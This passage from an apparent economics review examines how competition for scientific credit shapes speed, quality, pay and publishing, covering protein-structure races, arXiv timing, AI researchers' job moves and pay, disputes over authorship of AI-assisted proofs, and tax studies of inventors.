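Here *V* is the project's potential, *Q*(*m*) is the quality of the result, which rises with time, and *r* measures how much the scientist dislikes waiting. The term in brackets is the credit, *a* for the first team and *b* for the second, weighted by the chance of finishing first, *w*, which falls with time.

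Potential multiplies the whole expression, so with the rivals held fixed, the best finishing time is the same for important and minor projects. The model therefore predicts more hurry on important projects only because they attract more rivals.

To test this, Hill and Stein needed to know how promising each protein had looked before anybody solved its structure. They started with more than 4,000 variables that scientists could have known in advance, such as the type of protein, the organism and gene it came from, and how many papers had already discussed it. They then used a statistical procedure to pick the variables that best predicted how often other papers would cite the structure. The predictions explained only about 18 per cent of the variation in citations, but they separated promising proteins from less promising ones.

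They then compared proteins near the top of this ranking (the 90th percentile) with proteins near the bottom (the 10th). The promising ones were about 60 per cent more likely to be in a race. Teams finished them about two and a half months sooner, which is 11 per cent faster than the base of 1.8 years. The resulting structures scored 0.7 standard deviations lower on a quality index of three technical measures, including the level of detail the X-ray data can show. The data bank calculates or checks these measures itself, so authors can't inflate their own scores.

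The quality gap might exist because promising proteins are harder to solve, but adjusting for molecule size, which strongly predicts quality, reduced it by only a tenth. A better check comes from structural genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose job is to cover as many kinds of protein as possible. They write papers about only a fifth of their structures, so they have less to gain from priority. These groups spent slightly more time on promising proteins, not less, and their quality dropped by a smaller amount. If difficulty explained the whole gap, their work should have shown the same pattern as everyone else's.

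The evidence on quality is stronger than the evidence on speed. The bank's dates leave out the time spent growing the crystal, which can be slow. When Hill and Stein compared projects led by the same scientist, the time saved fell to about six weeks and was no longer statistically significant, while most of the quality gap remained. They also ran a survey experiment across several sciences that randomly varied how competitive a project appeared. Researchers who thought their project was very competitive chose to work faster and make fewer quality checks, though people don't always do what they say in surveys.

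It is also unclear how much sooner the world gets a good structure. Later teams made up most of the lost quality, but usually by repeating the whole experiment, at about $120,000 each time. Hill and Stein estimate that these repeat experiments have cost between $1.5 billion and $8.8 billion in total since 1971. The structural genomics groups deposited their structures more than a year sooner than other teams, largely because they seldom waited to write a paper. Their proteins were simpler on average, but the comparison still suggests that credit does not always speed up the release of results. A scientist working for credit may hurry the analysis and then withhold the structure until the manuscript is ready.

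### When rewarding priority does harm

Rushing need not make research worse if the people who give out credit can tell careful work from hasty work. In *Competition for priority harms the reliability of science but reforms can help*, Tiokhin, Yan and Morgan (2021) simulated what happens when they can't. Each simulated scientist had a preferred sample size. Larger samples gave more reliable answers but took longer to collect, so a rival was more likely to publish first. Each new generation tended to copy the most successful scientists of the last. When most of the reward went to whoever published first, small samples became the norm, and fiercer competition made them smaller still.

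The team then simulated some reforms. Scoop protection, under which a journal accepts a result that someone else has recently published, led to larger samples. So did increasing the effort needed to start each study, for instance by requiring scientists to register their plans in advance, because this most affected those who ran many quick studies. But increasing the reward for negative results made things worse, because studies that are too small often find nothing, and the simulated journals rewarded those results regardless of sample size.

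In his Springer Nature Communities account of the work, *What institutional reforms will make science more efficient and reliable?*, Tiokhin quotes a reviewer who found both main results "a bit inevitable given the assumptions of the model". That seems fair for the finding about small samples, but less so for the one about negative results. Some evidence from real people also supports the small-sample finding. In Tiokhin and Derex (2019), *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game*, volunteers gathered data before guessing a hidden fact, and those who had to compete to be first gathered less.

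*eLife* and the PLOS journals already offer scoop protection. Since journal placement accounts for nearly three-quarters of the citation gap between winners and losers, the same policy at *Nature* and *Science* might remove most of that gap, but it would not help a scientist who cares about having been first.

### Preprints and machine learning

AI researchers usually post preprints rather than wait for a journal, many of them on arXiv, a server physicists have used since 1991. Physicists there have timed their submissions to get attention. Haque and Ginsparg (2009) studied 23,165 astrophysics papers posted there from 2002 to 2004. Papers submitted by 16:00 US Eastern time went out that evening. Later ones went out the next day, roughly in order of arrival, so a paper sent just after 16:00 would head the next day's list. In the ten minutes after the deadline, authors submitted five times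 as many papers as in any ten-minute period outside the same half-hour.

Papers at the top of the list ended up with a median citation count 83 per cent higher than papers lower down. Much of this difference arose because authors tried to get their best work to the top. But some papers got there by accident, on days when few people had tried, and their median was still 44 per cent higher. One day at the top of the list was associated with a larger difference in citations than winning a protein race.

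A high place in arXiv's daily list is separate from priority. An author who submits just after the 16:00 deadline gets a better place, but the paper appears a day later. Waiting makes little sense if a rival is close behind. A paper submitted just before the deadline appears the same evening, though near the bottom of the list. Haque and Ginsparg (2010), in *Last but not Least*, found that last place also brought extra citations, and that in one community papers sent in the final twenty minutes did better still. They could only guess at the reason.

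In machine learning, Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, looked for simultaneous discoveries among 36,113 papers submitted between 2017 and 2025 to ICLR, one of the field's main conferences. Huang used a method from Kim, Kojaku and Ahn that finds papers from the same year that later research used in nearly the same way. Huang began with 483,809 pairs that had no author in common. Only 162 pairs remained after Huang checked that both papers had at least three citations and a clear topic, and only four of those pairs were on the same topic. Huang concluded that simultaneous discoveries are about ten times rarer in AI than in physics, and suggested that preprints are the reason. If a rival's paper is online within days, the second team reads it, cites it and builds on it, so work that began simultaneously looks as if one paper followed from the other.

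This explanation is plausible, but the count probably misses many races. Huang used only citations between ICLR papers, and found no later appearance of 71 per cent of rejected submissions. A team that gave up after a rival's preprint would not be in the data. The comparison with physics is also uneven. In 30 of the 64 simultaneous discoveries that Kim and colleagues confirmed by reading the papers, the same authors had spread one finding over several papers, and Huang's method excludes such cases. So the study is weak evidence that AI researchers seldom race, and it does not measure what the second team loses.

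### From proteins to AI

The protein results should carry over best to questions with one right answer, such as mathematical conjectures. The penalty for coming second may be even larger in mathematics. Hill and Stein point out that repeating an experiment has some value as a check, which could have softened the penalty in biology.

Being first by a month should matter less for a new AI model than for a scientific claim made with it, because the second company's model may be better or cheaper, and people will use it for that reason. Companies also know who their rivals are, whereas the protein teams mostly did not, so companies may judge the risk of losing more accurately. But they also have more occasions to be frightened by a rival's announcement.

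Preprints change who assigns credit. In structural biology, 80 per cent of those surveyed said they rarely or never circulated a paper before publication, so editors could penalise the second team by rejecting its paper. AI researchers can post a paper without an editor's approval. That could reduce the penalty for coming second, or it could leave credit to be decided by readers and reporters who notice only the first announcement.

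The effect on speed is harder to apply to AI. Hill and Stein measured the time from collecting the data to depositing the structure, a period of research work, and found at most an 11 per cent difference between the most and least promising proteins. An eager AI developer who is short of computing power can be unable to train a model any sooner, but can more easily cut testing and checking. If competition for credit affects AI developers as it did the biologists, it may affect how carefully they check a model more than how soon they can train it.

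The protein races have a great advantage as evidence about prestige because the winners had little to sell. Nobody can patent a natural protein in the United States, and patents on protein structures were rare even before the Supreme Court ruled them out in 2013. The winners hurried mainly for credit and the careers it brings. But Hill and Stein measured that credit in citations, and estimating how much of an AI company's prize is prestige requires a value in money.

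## Measuring what researchers give up for recognition

Suppose a scientist turns down $100,000 a year at a secretive company and takes $85,000 at one that lets her publish. If the two jobs are otherwise alike, publishing is worth at least $15,000 a year to her, and that $15,000 is her pay discount. Economists use the same reasoning to estimate how much extra pay people need to accept dangerous work.

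But jobs usually differ in other ways too, and so do the people who hold them. The economist Scott Stern found a way to address the differences between people in *Do Scientists Pay to Be Scientists?* (2004), which is still the usual starting point.

### Several offers to the same person

Suppose a strong candidate gets two job offers, $100,000 without publishing and $85,000 with it, and a weaker candidate gets $70,000 without and $60,000 with. Each would earn less by choosing to publish. But if the strong candidate takes the job with publishing and the weaker one takes the job without publishing, a salary survey will show the researcher who publishes earning $85,000 and the other earning $70,000, so publishing will appear to raise pay.

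This mistake is likely because able scientists have more to gain from a system that rewards whoever is first, and they can afford to give up some potential earnings to take part in it. Stern's solution was to compare job offers made to the same person, as Williams (2015) explains in *Scientific workforce*, lecture slides for an MIT economics course. This holds the candidate's ability constant, even if the economist can't measure it.

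Stern surveyed biologists who were finishing their first postdoctoral posts and looking for permanent jobs. His main sample was small, with 164 job offers to 66 people. He asked what salary each job offered, whether the employer permitted publication, how strongly it encouraged publication, and whether the scientist could continue their postdoctoral research. He combined the last three answers into an index of how scientific each job was.

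Stern found that more scientific jobs paid less when he compared offers made to the same person, although they seemed to pay more when he compared different people. The discount remained after he left out university jobs, which differ from company jobs in many other ways. Economists usually quote it as around a fifth or a quarter of salary.

The method depends on all the offers being serious, because a company that expects to be refused might name an unrealistic salary. Stern found that accepted and rejected offers looked similar, as did people with one offer and people with several. This is somewhat reassuring, but the sample had only 66 people.

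### Why the discount can be too small

Companies may also gain from letting scientists publish. Their staff keep up with outside research and may work better for it, and some of the gain may end up in their pay. In Stern's model, as Williams presents it, the salary offered is

$$w = \gamma\beta_0 + \gamma(\varphi\beta_s - \alpha_s)\,S$$

Here *S* is 1 if the job is scientific and 0 if it isn't, and *γ* is the scientist's ability. The company earns *β*₀ from each unit of ability, plus *β*ₛ if it takes part in science, and the scientist receives a fraction *φ* of *β*ₛ. The last term, *α*ₛ, is what the scientist would pay to do science, per unit of ability.

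In a hypothetical example, a scientist would earn $100,000 in a job that doesn't let her publish, and she values publishing at $25,000. If publishing makes her $20,000 more productive and she receives half of that gain in pay, the job that lets her publish pays $85,000 ($100,000 − $25,000 + $10,000). Stern's method would record a discount of $15,000, which is $10,000 less than publishing is worth to her.

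### Why it can be too large

The discount can also reflect things other than recognition. A job in which scientists continue their own research offers freedom as well as a chance of credit, and some people would accept lower pay for that freedom even if nobody ever read their papers.

Philippe Aghion and two colleagues built a model on this point in 2008, taking Stern's result as their evidence. In the version Williams gives, a university lets scientists choose their own projects and pays them *R*, while a company tells them to work on whatever is most likely to lead to a product. The company has to pay

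$$w = R + (1-\alpha)z$$

where *α* is the chance that the scientist would have chosen the practical project anyway and *z* is the compensation needed for working on something else. If *R* is $100,000, *α* is a half and *z* is $30,000, the company pays $115,000. The $15,000 difference looks exactly like a discount for recognition, though the model contains no recognition at all.

The model also predicts when companies will take control of research. Directing scientists costs a company *(1 − α)z* at every stage, but the benefit is larger when the research is close to a product or the product is valuable. We would therefore expect companies to direct their researchers more closely, and from an earlier stage, as AI models became worth more money.

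Researchers who accept lower pay so they can publish may also be investing that money rather than giving it up. Stern's biologists might have accepted less at first because a list of papers would bring them a better job in five years.

### Scientists who would stop publishing for nothing

People differ widely in how much pay they would give up to publish, which an average discount does not show. In *Not all scientists pay to be scientists*, Sauermann and Roach (2014) surveyed more than 1,900 science and engineering PhD candidates who were about to look for work. Some would not give up publishing for almost any amount of extra pay. But among those most likely to go into industrial research, more than a third would have given it up without any extra pay.

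In *The Price of Silence*, Sauermann and Roach asked 1,400 junior life scientists for the lowest salary each would accept at companies that differed only in their publishing rules. This avoids comparing unlike jobs, but the choices were hypothetical, whereas Stern's offers were real. Some scientists seemed to regard publishing as a burden.

People who cared about recognition from their peers, or about contributing to society, asked for more money to give up publishing, and people who cared about money asked for less. Those who thought themselves very able, or who had trained at leading universities, also asked for more, and they were more expensive to hire than other candidates even when the job allowed publishing.

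Because of these differences, a company that forbids publishing can hire from the third who don't mind and pay no premium. The pay discount in the data would then be close to zero, even though many other scientists care a great deal about publishing. The company might get weaker researchers, however, since Sauermann and Roach found that abler scientists generally cared more. They concluded that a company is unlikely to recruit top scientists unless it lets them publish.

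Researchers' reasons for wanting to publish also affect how long they will accept lower pay to do so. Someone who enjoys adding to public knowledge may accept it for a whole career, while someone who publishes to attract other employers will want a raise once the papers are out, or will leave.

### What AI researchers earn by leaving universities

No study has repeated Stern's comparison using AI researchers' job offers. The closest evidence comes from people who move between universities and companies. *Attention (And Money) Is All You Need* (Akcigit, Chikis and colleagues, 2026) linked publication records to US Census employment data and followed 42,000 AI researchers over two decades. The share working in industry rose from 48 per cent in 2001 to 68 per cent in 2019.

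The pay gap grew most among the highest earners. The annual earnings, in 2015 dollars, needed to be in the best-paid 1 per cent of AI researchers changed as follows.

| | 2001 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Industry | $595,000 | $1,940,000 |
| Universities | $301,000 | $392,000 |
| Difference | $294,000 | $1,548,000 |

The two groups in the last row contain different kinds of people, and many professors could not have got the industry job, so the row does not show how much salary professors give up for academic life. In a closer comparison, Akcigit and colleagues also found that researchers who left universities permanently for industry earned 63 per cent more than similar researchers who moved from one university to another. A researcher with the same prospects who stayed would be giving up about 39 per cent of the industry salary.

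Even that is a poor measure of what recognition is worth. A professor also gets tenure, students and a free choice of projects, and may dislike moving house. The people who left were probably the ones with the most to gain from leaving. At most, the 39 per cent measures how much they would have had to give up to keep everything an academic job offers, including recognition.

After the move they wrote 65 per cent fewer papers a year, while their patents rose more than sixfold from a low base. So for many AI researchers the money, the computing power or the work itself outweighed the loss of publications.

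### A paper as a job application

Publishing papers also helps researchers get jobs in which they publish less. In *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers*, Miserocchi, Noray and Wu (2026) studied about 18,000 people who first submitted to ICLR between 2017 and 2020. Because ICLR publishes referees' scores even for rejected papers, they could compare accepted authors with rejected authors who had similar scores and careers.

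An accepted paper raised the chance of moving to one of six large technology companies by 3 percentage points after one year and by 4.5 to 6.7 points in the next two years. The effect was largest for students and postdocs. Among students, acceptance helped men get into the big companies and women get tenure-track university posts.

Five years after their move, researchers at the big companies were publishing about 57 per cent less than those who had taken tenure-track posts. The gap was smaller in AI, at 46 per cent, and the companies' recruits produced more of the most highly cited AI papers. Fewer papers need not mean less recognition, since a researcher might reasonably prefer two famous papers to five obscure ones. The researchers may also have published unusually often before the move to get hired, which would exaggerate the fall in their output.

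The six companies were Alphabet, Meta, Amazon, Apple, Microsoft and IBM. OpenAI and Anthropic are not on the list, and the job histories end in 2023, so the study provides little evidence about the companies where much of the recent competition has taken place.

Wu (2024) studied how rival employers identify good researchers. About a quarter of computer science papers by industry researchers matched a patent application made at around the same time. The application stays secret for 18 months, but the paper is public. Researchers with a new paper moved between companies more often than colleagues without one. Publishing therefore has financial value even for researchers who don't care about esteem, and the pay that researchers give up for the right to publish will partly reflect that value.

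### Publishing as a way to recruit

If AI researchers like to publish, companies that badly need them should let them publish more. Ahmed tested this in *Scientists and Firm-level Appropriation Strategy in Artificial Intelligence Research*, using 200 million US job advertisements and 1.1 million publications. Companies that tried to recruit more AI staff went on to publish more AI papers, mostly in the fields where they were hiring. The effect was stronger when the jobs required a PhD.

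The causation could also run the other way, with companies that have more research to publish hiring more people. Ahmed dealt with this by using differences in companies' exposure to AI, which affect their need for staff but should not directly affect their publications. The papers the companies released were also less commercially valuable, so researchers got their names in print while the companies kept back what they could sell.

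RAND Forecasting Initiative's *The U.S. AI Industry's Demand for AI-Skilled Researchers Is Increasing* covers Apple, Amazon, Facebook, Google and Microsoft from 2013 to 2019. Their job advertisements for machine learning researchers increased more than sevenfold, but they published AI papers at a roughly constant rate. The need to recruit may still have led them to publish more than they otherwise would have, even as they published a shrinking share of their research. Each paper may also have taken more work.

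Both studies describe a period when the chance to publish was one of the main things a company could offer researchers besides money. By 2025, the pay companies offered had changed.

### The offers of 2025

In the summer of 2025, Meta set up a new AI group and tried to staff it with researchers from its rivals. Nearly all the widely reported figures for its pay offers came from competitors or from newspapers' unnamed sources.

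Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said on a podcast in June that Meta had offered his staff signing bonuses of $100 million, though he had an interest in making Meta look desperate. The Verge reported that Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer, told employees that only a few senior people had received offers on that scale, and that the offers weren't simply signing bonuses. Lucas Beyer, who left OpenAI for Meta with two close colleagues, publicly denied that they had received $100 million to sign. So Meta confirmed that it had made some very large offers, but not the amounts.

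The New York Times reported that Matt Deitke, a 24-year-old researcher with a start-up, turned down an offer from Meta of about $125 million over four years. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, then met with him, and Deitke accepted a new offer of about $250 million. If the report is right, his first refusal showed that he wanted more than $125 million, so it is not good evidence that he cared little about money.

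Andrew Tulloch, a co-founder of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, also refused Meta's offer at first. According to the Wall Street Journal, the package could have been worth as much as $1.5 billion over six years if Meta's shares did extremely well. A Meta spokesman called that description inaccurate and ridiculous. Tulloch joined Meta in October, on terms that neither side has published.

Dario Amodei said that many Anthropic employees had turned down offers from Meta and that some would not even talk to Zuckerberg. He also refused to match individual offers, because he thought it unfair to pay one person ten times as much as an equally skilled colleague whom Meta happened not to notice. Benjamin Mann, another Anthropic co-founder, said people refused because the best outcome at Meta was making money, while at Anthropic they could affect the future of humanity.

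That reason is neither money nor, on its face, recognition. Merton would have warned against accepting it entirely, but we need not assume that they were hiding a wish for fame. Some of them believe that AI is dangerous and that Anthropic is more careful than other companies, and they would consider a job at Meta worse at any salary.

Anthropic employees' shares make their refusals of Meta's offers harder to interpret. Investors valued Anthropic at $61.5 billion in March 2025, $183 billion that September and $380 billion in February 2026. An employee who turned down Meta in July 2025 and kept a large holding may have ended up richer as a result. Nobody could be sure of that at the time, but people who work at a fast-growing company are likely to be optimistic about its shares. To work out what such an employee gave up, we would need to know what she expected her shares to be worth, and no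 newspaper has reported that.

### Moves in 2026

Researchers continued to change employers in 2026, including some who had recently moved. In January, Barret Zoph, Luke Metz and Sam Schoenholz left Thinking Machines for OpenAI, where all three had worked before. Ruoming Pang had left Apple for Meta in July 2025 for a package that Bloomberg put at more than $200 million. Within a year, he had reportedly gone to OpenAI. Such packages usually pay out over several years, so if the reported sum was right, he probably gave up much of it. OpenAI may have made up the difference.

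Jerry Tworek, who helped develop OpenAI's reasoning models, left the company in January, saying he wanted to do research that was difficult to do there. Aghion and his colleagues include this freedom in their model, and it would show up as a pay discount if he earned less afterwards.

Companies have also recruited mathematicians. The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* (2026), a statement of principles drafted by sixteen mathematicians and other scholars, acknowledges that industry has offered some of their colleagues "lucrative jobs, monetary rewards, computing resources" and interesting work. It adds that universities were short of money at the time and academic jobs were insecure. A mathematician who leaves a series of temporary posts for an AI company may still value academic recognition, since she may never have had a secure academic job to give up.

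### Computing power and good colleagues

Employers also compete for researchers by offering computing power. Zuckerberg promised that Meta's new group would have more computing power per researcher than any other. He told The Information, a technology news site, that recruits used to ask how many people they would manage, but now wanted few people reporting to them and as many AI chips as possible.

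*A taste for science* (Roach and Sauermann, 2010) found that PhD students who preferred jobs in industry cared less about the usual academic rewards, and more about salary and access to resources, than those who preferred universities.

Many AI experiments are impossible without a great deal of computing power, so a researcher who wants credit might turn down a higher salary at a company with fewer chips. A study of salaries would show that she accepted lower pay, but only part of the difference would be money given up for recognition, namely the part she gave up to get results she could not have produced elsewhere. She might have given up the rest because she enjoys using a very large machine.

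Pay in the form of computing also speeds up research more directly than salary does. An extra $10 million in computing lets a researcher run experiments sooner, if the company can get the chips, while an extra $10 million in salary doesn't.

Colleagues also matter, and researchers often move in small groups. Beyer and his two colleagues worked together at Google before going to OpenAI and then to Meta. The three who returned to OpenAI in January 2026 also left together. Akcigit and colleagues describe an earlier example, in which Geoffrey Hinton sold Google the start-up that came out of his laboratory and then moved there in 2013 with his students Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever.

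Working with somebody famous makes good results more likely, but the Matthew effect gives the famous person more than a fair share of the credit. A young researcher who only wanted credit would have to weigh the better chance of good results against the smaller share of credit, while one who wanted to learn, or to be on the winning team, would not.

### Limits on publishing

When an employer restricts publishing, its researchers lose some recognition but keep the same jobs. If they value recognition highly, some should leave or ask for more money.

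By early 2023, Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, had told staff that Google would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made publication even harder. Researchers had to get approval from more reviewers, and papers on generative AI that the company considered strategic could be delayed six months. DeepMind replied that it still published hundreds of papers a year.

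The report drew on current and former researchers, one of whom called being unable to publish a "career killer". It also linked the new rules to some departures. The report is the most direct evidence that publication limits have driven people out of a frontier developer, but it doesn't give the number of departures, and former employees who talk to a newspaper are more likely than others to be unhappy. The phrase "career killer" also suggests a worry about future jobs as much as about esteem.

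The Information reported in October 2025 that researchers at FAIR, Meta's older AI laboratory, now needed further approval before publishing. The change reportedly upset Yann LeCun, FAIR's founder and a winner of computing's Turing Award, so much that he considered resigning as Meta's chief scientist. He announced in November that he was leaving to start a company. LeCun also had other reasons to go, as he had argued for years that the language models Meta was spending its money on would not lead to human-level intelligence.

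Most researchers at both companies stayed. Many others have joined OpenAI, which since 2023 has published little about how it builds its leading models. That could mean that they don't value publishing highly, or that the pay and computing power make up for losing it. They could also have had nowhere better to go. If every frontier developer restricts publishing, a researcher who wants to work on the largest models can't escape the restriction by changing jobs.

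The pay discount probably has only a small effect on the cost of frontier research. Suppose, with invented figures, that recognition lets a developer pay its researchers 20 per cent less, and that salaries are a fifth of its research costs, with computing most of the rest. The discount then lowers its costs by 4 per cent, enough for about 4 per cent more research effort. Recognition could still have a larger effect by making people work longer hours or by determining which company the best researchers join, but salaries don't measure either effect.

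### Whose name goes on the work

Even a published paper may bring researchers little credit if it doesn't name them. In May 2026 OpenAI announced that an internal model had disproved a conjecture by the mathematician Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The paper on the result had only one listed author, "OpenAI".

In Computational Complexity's *Authorship in the AI Age* (2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow describes a dispute over credit for a proof produced with an OpenAI model. A blog had named the employees who prompted the model and checked the proof. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI objected that the result belonged to the whole company, and that singling out the people at the end of the process was unfair to everyone who had built the model. Fortnow agrees with Bubeck about this paper, but thinks OpenAI should follow the example of the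 ATLAS collaboration if it publishes the paper formally. ATLAS put only the group's name at the top of a paper on the Higgs boson and listed nearly three thousand authors at the end.

Fortnow would treat a publicly released model differently. He argues that someone outside OpenAI who uses one to solve a problem should disclose that they used it, but needn't make OpenAI a co-author. The credit would then go to whoever wrote the prompt, and the people who built the model would get none.

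Quanta Magazine reported in November 2026 that Anthropic lists its model Claude as the author on mathematics papers. Many publishers would refuse such a paper because they follow the Committee on Publication Ethics, which says that AI tools can't be authors since they can't take responsibility for the work. Pennock (2026) makes the same argument at length in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* and also objects to calling these tools scientists.

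Listing a company as an author can also conflict with publishers' rules. Silicon Reckoner's *Quick clarification on authorship* quotes the rules of the Association for Computing Machinery, a large publisher of computer science, which require every author to be an identifiable human being and do not currently permit collective authorship. Companies can avoid these rules by posting their papers themselves.

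One of the values of mathematics listed in the *Leiden Declaration* is that particular authors take credit for a result and responsibility for its correctness. The declaration says that credit should not go to automated systems, because AI "may obscure, but does not replace, the collective human labor behind a result". More than 2,100 mathematicians signed it within nine days, according to *Protecting the Values of Mathematics as It Adapts to AI* (Harris, 2026). The International Mathematical Union has endorsed it.

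The declaration is partly about fairness to the people whose earlier work the models learned from, and listing OpenAI's staff would not help those people. Fortnow answers that researchers cite the work they build on and don't make its authors co-authors. That is reasonable when the source is known, but a model's output often doesn't show where an idea came from.

### Being known without being named

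Names on papers have been worth a lot of money in AI. Eight Google researchers were named on the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. All eight later left Google, and seven of them founded or co-founded companies. One, Noam Shazeer, returned in 2024 in a deal with his company, Character.AI, for which Google reportedly paid about $2.7 billion. Investors would have had more trouble finding these researchers if the paper had credited only Google.

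A company therefore has a financial reason to leave names off, whatever Bubeck's own reasons were. Wu points out that employers can take advantage of knowing better than outsiders how good their staff are. A rival can't easily bid for a researcher whose work it can't identify, so her employer can pay her less than if her name had been on the famous result she contributed to.

It is hard to keep secret who did what in a small field. People change jobs and tell their new employers, and researchers give talks and post about their work. Former colleagues are probably the best-informed recruiters, which may be one reason groups of friends move together. Contributor lists also help employers a little. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 named the company as author but listed hundreds of people by the part of the project they had worked on, so an employer could learn who was involved but not who came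 up with the ideas.

Students and people outside well-connected laboratories have the most to lose, because recruiters have no former colleagues to ask about them. These students and outsiders also benefited most from having a paper accepted at ICLR.

Etingof and Gerovitch (2026), in *Mathematics of the Future*, expect AI to end the "ownership culture" in mathematics, in which careers depend on priority and lists of publications. They want universities to consider talks, discussion and oral examinations as well as papers when hiring, because a paper no longer shows how much its author understands. An AI company could do the same, but an oral examination takes far longer than reading a name on a paper, so the company would first have to decide whom to examine.

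Nobody seems to have measured how much more pay a researcher would want for work that carries only the company's name. Stern's method would suit the question well, but it would require researchers who each have an offer from a company that names its authors and another from one that doesn't.

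## Comparing cases where only the money or only the honour changed

A better job usually brings a researcher both more money and more honour, so job choices can't show how much each matters. Economists therefore look for events that changed only one of them, such as a new tax or a new medal, and compare people the event affected with similar people it didn't. Suppose, with invented figures, that a new rule takes away most of what professors earn from their inventions. Over the next few years, their patents fall by 50 per cent, while patents by company engineers fall by 10 per cent. Something else probably lowered everyone's patents by 10 per cent, and the rule caused the rest of the drop.

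If people do less when their pay falls, money mattered to them. If they carry on as before, they may be working for honour, out of curiosity, or because the reduced pay is still better than they could get elsewhere.

### Norway's professors lose their patents

Until 2003, Norwegian university researchers owned whatever they invented, under a rule known as the professor's privilege. A reform then gave universities most of the rights, as is usual in the United States. Professors could still publish under their own names, so the reform reduced the money they could make from an invention but left their scientific credit largely unchanged.

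Hvide and Jones (2018) used records of Norwegian workers, companies and patents to compare university researchers with people outside the universities. After the reform, university researchers started companies and patented inventions at half the previous rate. The quality of their start-ups and patents fell too, so they had not given up only their weakest ideas.

The reform took away control as well as income, since a professor who wanted to start a company now had to deal with the university first. Patents and start-ups are also the parts of academic work most closely tied to money. A professor who stops patenting may do the same research and publish it instead, so the fact that patents fell by half need not mean that research slowed.

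### A century of American taxes

Taxes are a cleaner test because they change what people keep without changing who owns the work. Ufuk Akcigit, who also studied AI researchers' moves to industry, worked on two large studies of taxes and inventors. In one, *Taxation and Innovation in the Twentieth Century* (2021), Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues followed everyone who had patented in the United States since 1920. Tax rates differed between states and changed often. The researchers compared inventors in the same state and year but in different tax brackets, to avoid mistaking a local boom for the effect of a tax. They also repeated the analysis using only federal tax changes, which no single state controls.

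They found that inventors produced about 0.8 per cent fewer patents when personal income tax left them with 1 per cent less of their income, an elasticity of about 0.8. Citations to the patents fell slightly more, with an elasticity of about 1, and the average quality of a patent barely changed.

The contest formula describes spending. If patents fell in proportion to spending, which they may not, an elasticity of 0.8 would mean that prestige made up a fifth of the prize after tax. The same elasticity could also come from inventors who cared only about money and whose last few hours of work each week produced little.

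Taxes on company profits reduced patents by inventors who worked for companies, with an elasticity of 0.49, but not patents by independent inventors. The taxes should not have this effect on a company that wants only profit and can deduct all its research costs, as in the contest example. But Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues point out that some costs, such as an inventor's extra effort, may not be deductible, and that a company that can't borrow may have to pay for research out of past profits. They also warn that the response of a company's inventors is partly the company's decision.

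The elasticities were larger for whole states, between 0.8 and 1.8 for personal tax and between 1.3 and 2.8 for company tax, because inventors also moved between states. These moves do not slow the country's research, so the state figures overstate how much taxes affect its pace.

### Where the best inventors live

Inventors who move abroad keep most of their reputation, so a difference in tax between two countries changes the money and leaves the honour roughly the same. In *Taxation and the International Mobility of Inventors*, Akcigit, Baslandze and Stantcheva (2015) compared "superstars", the 1 per cent of inventors with the best patent records, with less successful inventors, because a change in the top tax rate affects mainly people who earn enough to pay it. The study covers 1977 to 2003, according to their summary, *How tax rates influence the migration of superstar inventors*.

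The elasticity was about 1 for foreign superstars and 0.03 for those living in their home country. If a country raises its top tax rate from 40 to 46 per cent, a top earner keeps 54 cents of each extra dollar instead of 60, or 10 per cent less. The country would then have about 10 per cent fewer foreign superstars and 0.3 per cent fewer of its own.

The superstars who stayed at home may still have cared about money. An earlier study of European footballers, which Akcigit, Grigsby and colleagues cite, found much the same pattern, with elasticities of 1 for foreign players and 0.15 for domestic ones, and footballers have no scientific reputation to protect. People have families and friends at home, and those who have already moved abroad for work move again more easily. American inventors also responded much more to a state's taxes if they came from another state.

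Few inventors emigrate. According to the Washington Center for Equitable Growth's *What Makes an Inventor a Superstar?*, 4.6 per cent of superstars move internationally, compared with 0.6 per cent of typical inventors. Inventors at multinational companies were more likely to take advantage of lower taxes elsewhere, and inventors whose company did much of its research in one country were less sensitive to that country's taxes. These findings concern where inventors work, and those who move to a country with lower taxes may not work any harder there.

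### Why a star might ignore a tax

Bell, Chetty and colleagues (2019), in *Do Tax Cuts Produce More Einsteins?*, linked patents to tax returns for 1.2 million American inventors. They followed inventors born between 1959 and 1962 through their forties, when the median income was $114,000 a year. The best-paid 1 per cent made more than $1.6 million a year and took 22 per cent of the group's total income. Inventors with the most highly cited patents averaged over $1 million. Royalties made up less than 3 per cent of income even for inventors with highly cited patents, and most of the reward for a good invention came through salaries and businesses.

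They then built a model in which people choose between inventing and an ordinary job at a fixed wage. People who never come across invention as children don't consider it as a career. The others differ in ability, which follows a Pareto distribution, a standard way to describe very unequal incomes. Its shape parameter *β* gets closer to 1 as the inequality grows. If people know their ability when they choose a career, a tax at rate *τ* on inventors' income has these effects:

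$$\text{number of inventors} \propto (1-\tau)^{\beta} \qquad \text{total innovation} \propto (1-\tau)^{\beta-1}$$

Total innovation here weights each invention by its value. With *β* at 1.26, which matches the tax records, a 40 per cent tax reduces the number of inventors by 48 per cent but total innovation by only 12.5 per cent. The people who leave would have gained little from inventing. A star who could earn $1 million as an inventor or $100,000 in an ordinary job still has $600,000 after the tax, so she stays.

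A star inventor who cares only about money might still ignore a tax because she is so well paid. So even where taxes have little effect on the best inventors, the tax studies can't establish that these inventors work for prestige.

Bell and colleagues come closer to addressing motives other than money in a version of their model where luck causes most of the differences in income, so that inventing is like buying a lottery ticket. If people dislike risk, the 40 per cent tax reduces total innovation by only 9.4 per cent, because it takes money mainly from winners who already have plenty. They reason that people who enter such a risky career must get something besides money from it. They may be right, but some people may just overestimate their chances. If people didn't mind risk, the same tax would reduce innovation by 70.5 per cent, so the result depends heavily on how much the model assumes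 people dislike risk.

These are predictions from a model, and Bell and colleagues say they have no direct evidence for them. The model also covers only the choice of career, not how hard people work once they become inventors.

### Medals for farm machinery

From 1839 the Royal Agricultural Society of England held a show almost every year and offered cash and medals for the best new farm machines. *Inducement Prizes and Innovation* (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas, 2011) covers 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards over a century, along with British patents from the same years.

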